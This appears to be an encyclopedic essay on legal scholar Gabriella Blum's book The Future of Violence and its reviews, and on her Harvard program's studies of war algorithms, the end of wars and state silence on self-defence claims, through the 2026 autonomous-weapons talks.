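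Lewis has a point about the phrase, though it was not far from the truth for prisoners, at least. The book's chapter shows that Bush's lawyers defended targeted killing under the laws of war, so they did not think that no law applied. But they claimed the powers that those laws give an army and denied prisoners the protections. In February 2002 Bush decided that no part of the Geneva Conventions applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda, and the US Supreme Court rejected that position in 2006.

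### The Future of Violence

Wittes came to national security law through journalism. Chicago-Kent College of Law says he covered the Justice Department for a legal newspaper before working at *The Washington Post* from 1997 to 2006. When the book came out, he was a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution and editor-in-chief of Lawfare.

Many of its ideas appear in *Invisible Threats*, an essay Blum published in June 2012. She asks readers to imagine finding a spider in the shower. It may be a real spider, harmless or venomous, or a neighbour's $49.95 surveillance drone sending pictures to a sports bar. Or a business rival, on holiday in Provence, may have sent it to take a blood sample, check the DNA and inject an undetectable poison. Blum cites an uncertain estimate that insect-sized drones would be in use by 2030.

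In her view, three features of such weapons make violence more likely. They are cheap enough to spread widely, they work from a distance, and they hide the user's identity, so an attacker has less fear of punishment. They also make it harder to apply the law, which treats an attack differently depending on whether it is a war or a crime and whether it comes from inside the country or abroad, because the victim in the shower doesn't know either of these things.

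When the essay appeared, Wittes (2012), in *Gabriella Blum on Spiders and "Invisible Threats"*, described it as part of a larger project on which he and Blum were already working, so it was not quite the origin of the book. Harvard Law School dates Blum's interest in the subject to the first drone killings of the early 2000s, when she saw that drones, unlike military aircraft, would be available to everyone. In February 2013 she brought generals, former officials, scientists and financial experts to Harvard to discuss the threat. Wittes and Blum (2015) used the spider again in *Wall Street Journal Essay Adapted from "The Future of Violence"*.

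In a post announcing *The Future of Violence*, Wittes and Blum say the book is about how to govern a world in which anyone can attack anyone from anywhere. They call this a world of "many-to-many" threats. Networked computers, biotechnology and robotics give individuals powers that once belonged to states, and make everyone easier to attack. This is a problem for political theory as well as for the police. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that people give up some freedom to a strong state because it can protect them. If the state can no longer do so, they have less reason to obey it.

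Kathryn Urban's review in American University's *Book Review* describes one of the book's cases, a hacker called OxOmar who claimed to be Saudi, attacked thousands of Israelis online and promised to destroy Israel. Israel could treat him as a thief, a terrorist or an enemy in war, and each choice would give it different powers and limits. But none would help much if he was in a country that refused to arrest him, or if nobody knew who he was.

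The authors still think the state must be the main source of security and would give it more power to watch people, with safeguards against abuse and discrimination. They compare the internet with Roman roads, which the empire built for travellers and soldiers and then had to patrol because bandits used them too. They reject the idea that every gain in security reduces liberty. Airport screening, for example, is intrusive, but people are freer to travel when they expect to arrive safely. They also think "privacy" is a poor name for what people want to protect, since most people hand over personal data every day in return for services. Blum told Harvard Law School that she would accept some government surveillance if it protected her from "lots of Little Brothers with far less accountability than democratic government has".

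In one of their weaker examples, they point out that customers are glad when a credit card company watches their spending for fraud. But a customer can change companies, and the company cannot put him in prison. They also make a case for letting law enforcement gather the kind of metadata, such as records of who called whom, that the National Security Agency had been collecting. Two months after the book was published, a federal appeals court ruled that the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records was illegal, and Congress ended it that June. Their argument depends on safeguards that work, but the programme's safeguards had not worked well enough, since it had run for years under secret court orders.

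Private companies own most of the networks and make most of the devices, so the authors want them to do much more. Governments would require safety features in computer, biological and robotic products, as they require airbags in cars, and would make software companies liable for some of the harm that insecure products cause. The European Union made a similar change in 2024, when it extended its product liability rules to software, for products sold from December 9, 2026.

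Blum expected more states to act alone across borders, including by targeted killing. She hoped that closer cooperation, perhaps even a multinational police force, would prevent a worldwide "Wild West". In another Air Force review, Cameron Pringle praised *The Future of Violence* but thought its authors had "undue faith in international law and norms". Urban also thought they relied too heavily on law, and she wanted to know how international policing could become more effective than Interpol, which mostly passes information between national forces.

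The most hostile review of *The Future of Violence* came from Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Harper (2015) argued that the book rebuilds the whole social order on a premise it never proves. "Most people are nice," he wrote, and new technology helps them defend themselves as well as attack. He mocked the fear of drones with a story about one that fell on a parade in Massachusetts and slightly hurt a man, who declined treatment. He would have preferred careful studies of particular technologies.

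Harper is more convincing about drones than about disease. If each attacker can hurt only a few people, the total harm depends on how many attackers there are, so it matters a great deal that most people are nice. An engineered virus could spread from one person's act to millions, so the danger would remain even if almost everyone were nice. Harper accepts that virology may be an exception, though he notes that controls already exist. His demand for separate studies is a fair criticism of a book that treats computers, germs and robots as examples of one problem.

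Other reviewers liked the book's questions better than its answers. Austin (2015), reviewing *The Future of Violence* for computer security specialists, called it important but disagreed with many of its proposals. Kirkus Reviews found it "ambitious yet dry". The book won the 2015 Palmer Prize, which made Blum the first person to win the prize twice. Urban revisited it six years after publication, during the Covid-19 pandemic. She thought the technical examples had dated, as its authors had predicted, but that the discussion of what states owe their citizens had not.

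Blum does not seem to have returned to the argument in print since, but others have continued to study the threat. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point warns that extremists could copy the fast, cheap drones used in Ukraine, and that 3-D printing and artificial intelligence are making this easier. In Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026), analysts said that the jihadi movement could no longer mount an attack as sophisticated as September 11, but that advanced technology now posed an equally dangerous terrorist threat. The evidence so far is mixed. The Islamic State dropped grenades from hobby drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017, much as Wittes and Blum would have expected, but it was an organised army that held territory. Most killings by cheap drones have happened in wars between states, above all in Ukraine, and lone attackers have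 rarely used them.

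## What has she done as faculty director of Harvard's program on armed conflict?

Blum is the faculty director of the Harvard Law School Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (HLS PILAC). With two colleagues there, she has written long studies of military software, how wars legally end, and what it means when states stay silent about each other's use of force. *War-Algorithm Accountability*, the study of software, came out the year after *The Future of Violence* and is mostly about technology used by armies rather than individuals.

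### Staff, funding and a rule against advocacy

PILAC was founded in 2014, according to *War or Peace*, a Harvard Law School interview with its founding director, Naz Modirzadeh. The Swiss foreign ministry supplied the seed money. Switzerland is an obvious backer because it is the official keeper of the Geneva Conventions, but it also takes part in some of the debates PILAC studies. The 2016 study examines Swiss policy on autonomous weapons along with four other national policies.

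PILAC does not engage in advocacy or take institutional positions, according to its *About PILAC*, though its contributors may express their own views. By contrast, the law school's International Human Rights Clinic published a report on fully autonomous weapons with Human Rights Watch in 2012, and the next April activists launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to ban such weapons. PILAC is not entirely neutral, however, because it also aims to reaffirm "the centrality of international law" in regulating war, and some scholars doubt that the law deserves that place.

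Just Security's *Welcome to Harvard Law School’s Program on International Law and Armed Conflict* lists the program's first research topics as humanitarian protection in territory that armed groups control, medical care for wounded fighters, and the information a commander needs before launching an attack. Blum knew the last topic well, since the Israeli army's lawyers had argued over how good the intelligence had to be before a targeted killing.

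Just Security described Blum and Modirzadeh as heading the new program together, but HLS PILAC's *Contact* page lists Blum as faculty director, Modirzadeh as founding director and Dustin Lewis as research director. Modirzadeh is a professor of practice who writes mainly about the use of force, the UN Security Council and counterterrorism. Lewis, who was PILAC's senior researcher in early 2017, is also an associate of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. PILAC's pages do not explain how the three divide the work. Lewis probably did the largest share of the research and drafting for their three joint studies, since his name comes first on all of them and alphabetical order would put Blum first.

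### Why "war algorithms"?

In 2016 diplomats, campaigners and lawyers were arguing about "autonomous weapon systems" without agreeing on what the term meant. Some used it for an automated part of an existing weapon, others for a machine that could sense, learn and attack by itself. They disagreed over whether to ban the weapons or regulate them under existing law, often with different machines in mind.

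In *War-Algorithm Accountability*, Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh (2016) proposed shifting the focus to war algorithms. They define a war algorithm as one that is written in computer code, put into effect through "a constructed system", and "capable of operating in relation to armed conflict". An algorithm is a set of step-by-step instructions, and the constructed system is the machinery that carries them out, such as a gun turret, a missile or a drone.

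One reason for the new term is that a debate about weapons leaves out the other ways an army can use such software, such as moving supplies, guarding prisoners or treating the wounded. The other reason is that much of the technology is modular. The code that steers a delivery truck may also steer an armed vehicle, so a regulator who looks only at finished weapons may miss the most important part.

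Software that learns causes the hardest legal problems. *Accountability for Algorithmic Autonomy in War*, a summary by Blum, Lewis and Modirzadeh (2016) for Lawfare, names four concepts it strains: attribution, control, foreseeability and "reconstructability". To hold someone responsible, a court usually has to know whose act it was, whether that person had control and could have foreseen the result, and what happened. Each of these is harder to establish if a program has changed its own behaviour since its makers tested it.

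The study is also a reference work. It profiles more than three dozen weapons that commentators have called autonomous, catalogues the positions of dozens of governments and lists over 400 sources. It found that no rule of customary law specific to autonomous weapons had yet formed, so armies had to apply general rules, such as distinction and proportionality, that states had agreed on without such machines in mind.

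The main weakness of the new term is its breadth. It covers a missile-defence system that chooses its own targets, but also a phone app that helps a soldier find a petrol station. The definition doesn't mention autonomy, although the authors' main concern is a system that can help make and carry out a decision "without further human intervention". A treaty on everything the term covers would be unworkable. The term is more useful earlier, when lawyers are listing the software an army uses and working out which of it needs rules.

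### Three routes to accountability

Suppose an army's software combines drone video with phone records and gives a commander a list of buildings to bomb. He has two minutes to consider each. He approves a building the software marked as a command post, but it is a family's home, and nine people die.

Many definitions of an autonomous weapon would exclude this software because a person made the final decision, but it is clearly a war algorithm. In the study's executive summary, HLS PILAC sets out three ways someone might be held accountable for it, adapted from earlier work on the accountability of international organisations.

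The first is state responsibility. A claimant must identify a rule of international law, show that someone broke it, attribute the breach to a state and deal with any valid excuse. The state then owes a remedy, such as compensation. Attribution is easy here, because the commander is a member of the state's armed forces, and nobody has to decide whether he or the programmer was more at fault. The breach is harder to prove. The law requires an army to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it does not make every mistake unlawful. The case would depend on what the army knew about the software's error rate and whether two minutes was long enough to check.

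The second route is individual responsibility for international crimes, and it would probably fail. To convict the commander of attacking civilians, prosecutors at the International Criminal Court would have to prove that he meant to attack them, but he believed he was bombing a command post. The programmers were even further from the decision and may never have heard of the town. If anyone were punished, it would most likely be the commander, whose approval may have been little more than a formality. HLS PILAC's text of the study's conclusion cites the researcher M. C. Elish, who calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash.

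The third route, called "scrutiny governance", covers monitoring, regulation and other checks on the people who design, develop or use a war algorithm, whether or not anyone is legally liable. In the example, the army could test the software on old cases before using it, let outsiders audit it, and record what the commander saw on his screen and for how long. Engineers could build this record-keeping into the system, and their profession could adopt a code of conduct. This is the only one of the three routes designed to work before anyone dies. It also makes the other two more practical because it produces records, and a court can do little without them.

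Blum and her co-authors recommend using all three, because they doubt that states will enforce the formal law. They note that in December 2015 the parties to the Geneva Conventions failed to agree even on a new forum to discuss compliance. But the third route is also hard to enforce, because an army that will not submit to a court is unlikely to show outsiders its targeting software, and many of the paper's suggestions are voluntary.

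They also list judgements that software may be unable to make, such as whether an attack would be proportionate, or whether there is enough doubt about a person that an army must presume he is a civilian. A program can calculate that a building is 80 percent likely to be a command post, but it cannot determine whether the other 20 percent is too much doubt. Someone has to choose a threshold, perhaps an engineer, months before the attack. That choice matters as much as the commander's, and people debating whether a human "pulls the trigger" can easily miss it.

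### Can law govern such software at all?

In April 2017, eight months after the study came out, the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which trained software to recognise objects in drone footage so that analysts would not have to watch all of it. By that December the military was reportedly using it in the Middle East and Africa. Maven met the definition of a war algorithm, although the usual debate about autonomous weapons did not cover it because it did not fire anything.

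Kendall (2019) recounts in *Law's Ends* that after the press revealed in 2018 that Google was working on Project Maven, some employees resigned and thousands signed a petition. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles ruling out AI for weapons. This was close to the "community self-regulation" that PILAC had suggested. It worked quickly, but its effect was limited because other companies took on the work.

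Kendall challenges the basic assumption of PILAC's study, that international law can govern these systems, though she does not discuss the study itself. She starts from the legal scholar Gregor Noll's argument that law works by addressing a human mind that can understand a rule and decide how to apply it. Code only executes commands, so in Noll's view law cannot govern artificial intelligence. PILAC hosted a lecture by Noll on this argument.

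Noll's argument is strongest for a weapon that acts with nobody involved. In the example of the bombed house, the law can still address the commander, the officers who bought the software and the engineers who set its threshold. PILAC makes the same point when it writes that humans design, develop and deploy the technology. The difficulty in such a case is that responsibility is spread across so many people that none of them may have enough of it to be punished.

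Kendall's own objection, which is harder to answer, is that even if the law could govern military software, it would protect some people much better than others. European powers wrote the early treaties on the laws of war in the decades when they were dividing up Africa. In the 1920s, British and American lawyers used almost entirely European examples when they discussed the bombing of civilians, although most of the bombs fell on colonies. She expects powerful states to use autonomous weapons similarly, on the territory of weaker ones. She therefore puts more hope in refusals like that of Google's employees than in new legal rules.

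PILAC admits that enforcement is poor but does not consider whether it is poor in a way that favours the strong. Blum came closer to that question in her 2011 article on whether stronger armies should accept stricter limits. But her disagreement with Kendall goes well beyond software. Kendall distrusts the reasoning by which the law excuses some civilian deaths as the lesser evil, while Blum has argued for giving that reasoning more room.

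### When wars end, and what silence means

PILAC's second joint study grew out of a question about the war in Afghanistan. In 2014, when many people expected President Obama to end the war, Modirzadeh and her colleagues asked officers, scholars and aid organisations' lawyers how anyone would know that it was over. Some said when the last detainee went free, others when the fighting stopped or the enemy was completely defeated. In *Indefinite War*, Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2017) argue that international law often gives no clear answer, above all for wars between a state and an armed group. They describe four possible tests for when such a war ends: when the fighting is no longer intense or the group no longer organised, when military operations have generally closed, when there is no reasonable risk that fighting will resume, or when the parties reach a peaceful settlement. The choice of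 test determines whether a government may go on killing and detaining people under the rules of war. International judges have endorsed the last test, but al-Qaeda is unlikely ever to sign a settlement, so under that test the American war against it might never end. The study is part of a PILAC project on the goals of war, a subject close to that of Blum's lecture on victory.

The third study deals with the law on when states may use force at all. Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council. Other governments usually make no public reply, and some lawyers treat their silence as acceptance of the state's legal argument. Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) examine this practice in *Quantum of Silence* and conclude that no amount of silence has "clear doctrinal force". A government may stay quiet because it agrees, but it may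 also be afraid of a powerful ally or not have read the report. Lewis also edited an accompanying catalogue of the self-defence reports that states sent to the Council from 1945 to 2018, which fourteen student researchers helped compile. The catalogue is probably the most useful part, since anyone can search it to check which state claimed what, even if they reject the study's conclusion.

### PILAC's later work on AI, and the talks in Geneva

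Blum helped introduce the idea of war algorithms, but her colleagues have since done most of the visible work on it. Lewis took the early findings to China in 2016. In 2018, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a funding body, announced a two-year, $280,000 grant for research on how different countries design, use and test such software. Hwang names Modirzadeh and Lewis as the researchers in *AI Initiative Supporting Independent Analysis on the Algorithms of War* and does not mention Blum. Lewis spoke on the subject in New Delhi that October and later presented project results in Stockholm.

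He has continued to represent PILAC at expert meetings. In April 2026 he went to Kyiv for a discussion convened by the International Committee of the Red Cross on how to check that weapons are lawful when many different people develop and modify them. Such reviews are easier when a ministry buys a finished missile than when a small workshop changes a drone's software every few weeks. HLS PILAC also lists an event it organised with the Swiss government on how international law applies to AI in war. Blum may well have had a say in this work as faculty director, but public credit goes to Lewis and, for the grant, Modirzadeh.

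Meanwhile, governments have kept to the narrower subject of weapons. Their talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add new agreements. When PILAC's study came out, they had held three annual rounds of informal meetings and had not yet decided whether to set up a formal group of experts. They later did, and PILAC held a side event when the group met in 2017.

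Nine years later there is still no treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted binding rules in 2026, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

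Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh had predicted much of this in 2016, when they wrote that states would probably avoid binding rules while they were unsure who would gain most from the technology. Their broader term would not have solved that problem, since a government that refuses limits on its autonomous weapons is even less likely to accept limits on all its military software. But with the narrower term, governments could agree on a treaty in 2028 that does not apply to software that only recommends targets, depending on how they define an autonomous weapon.
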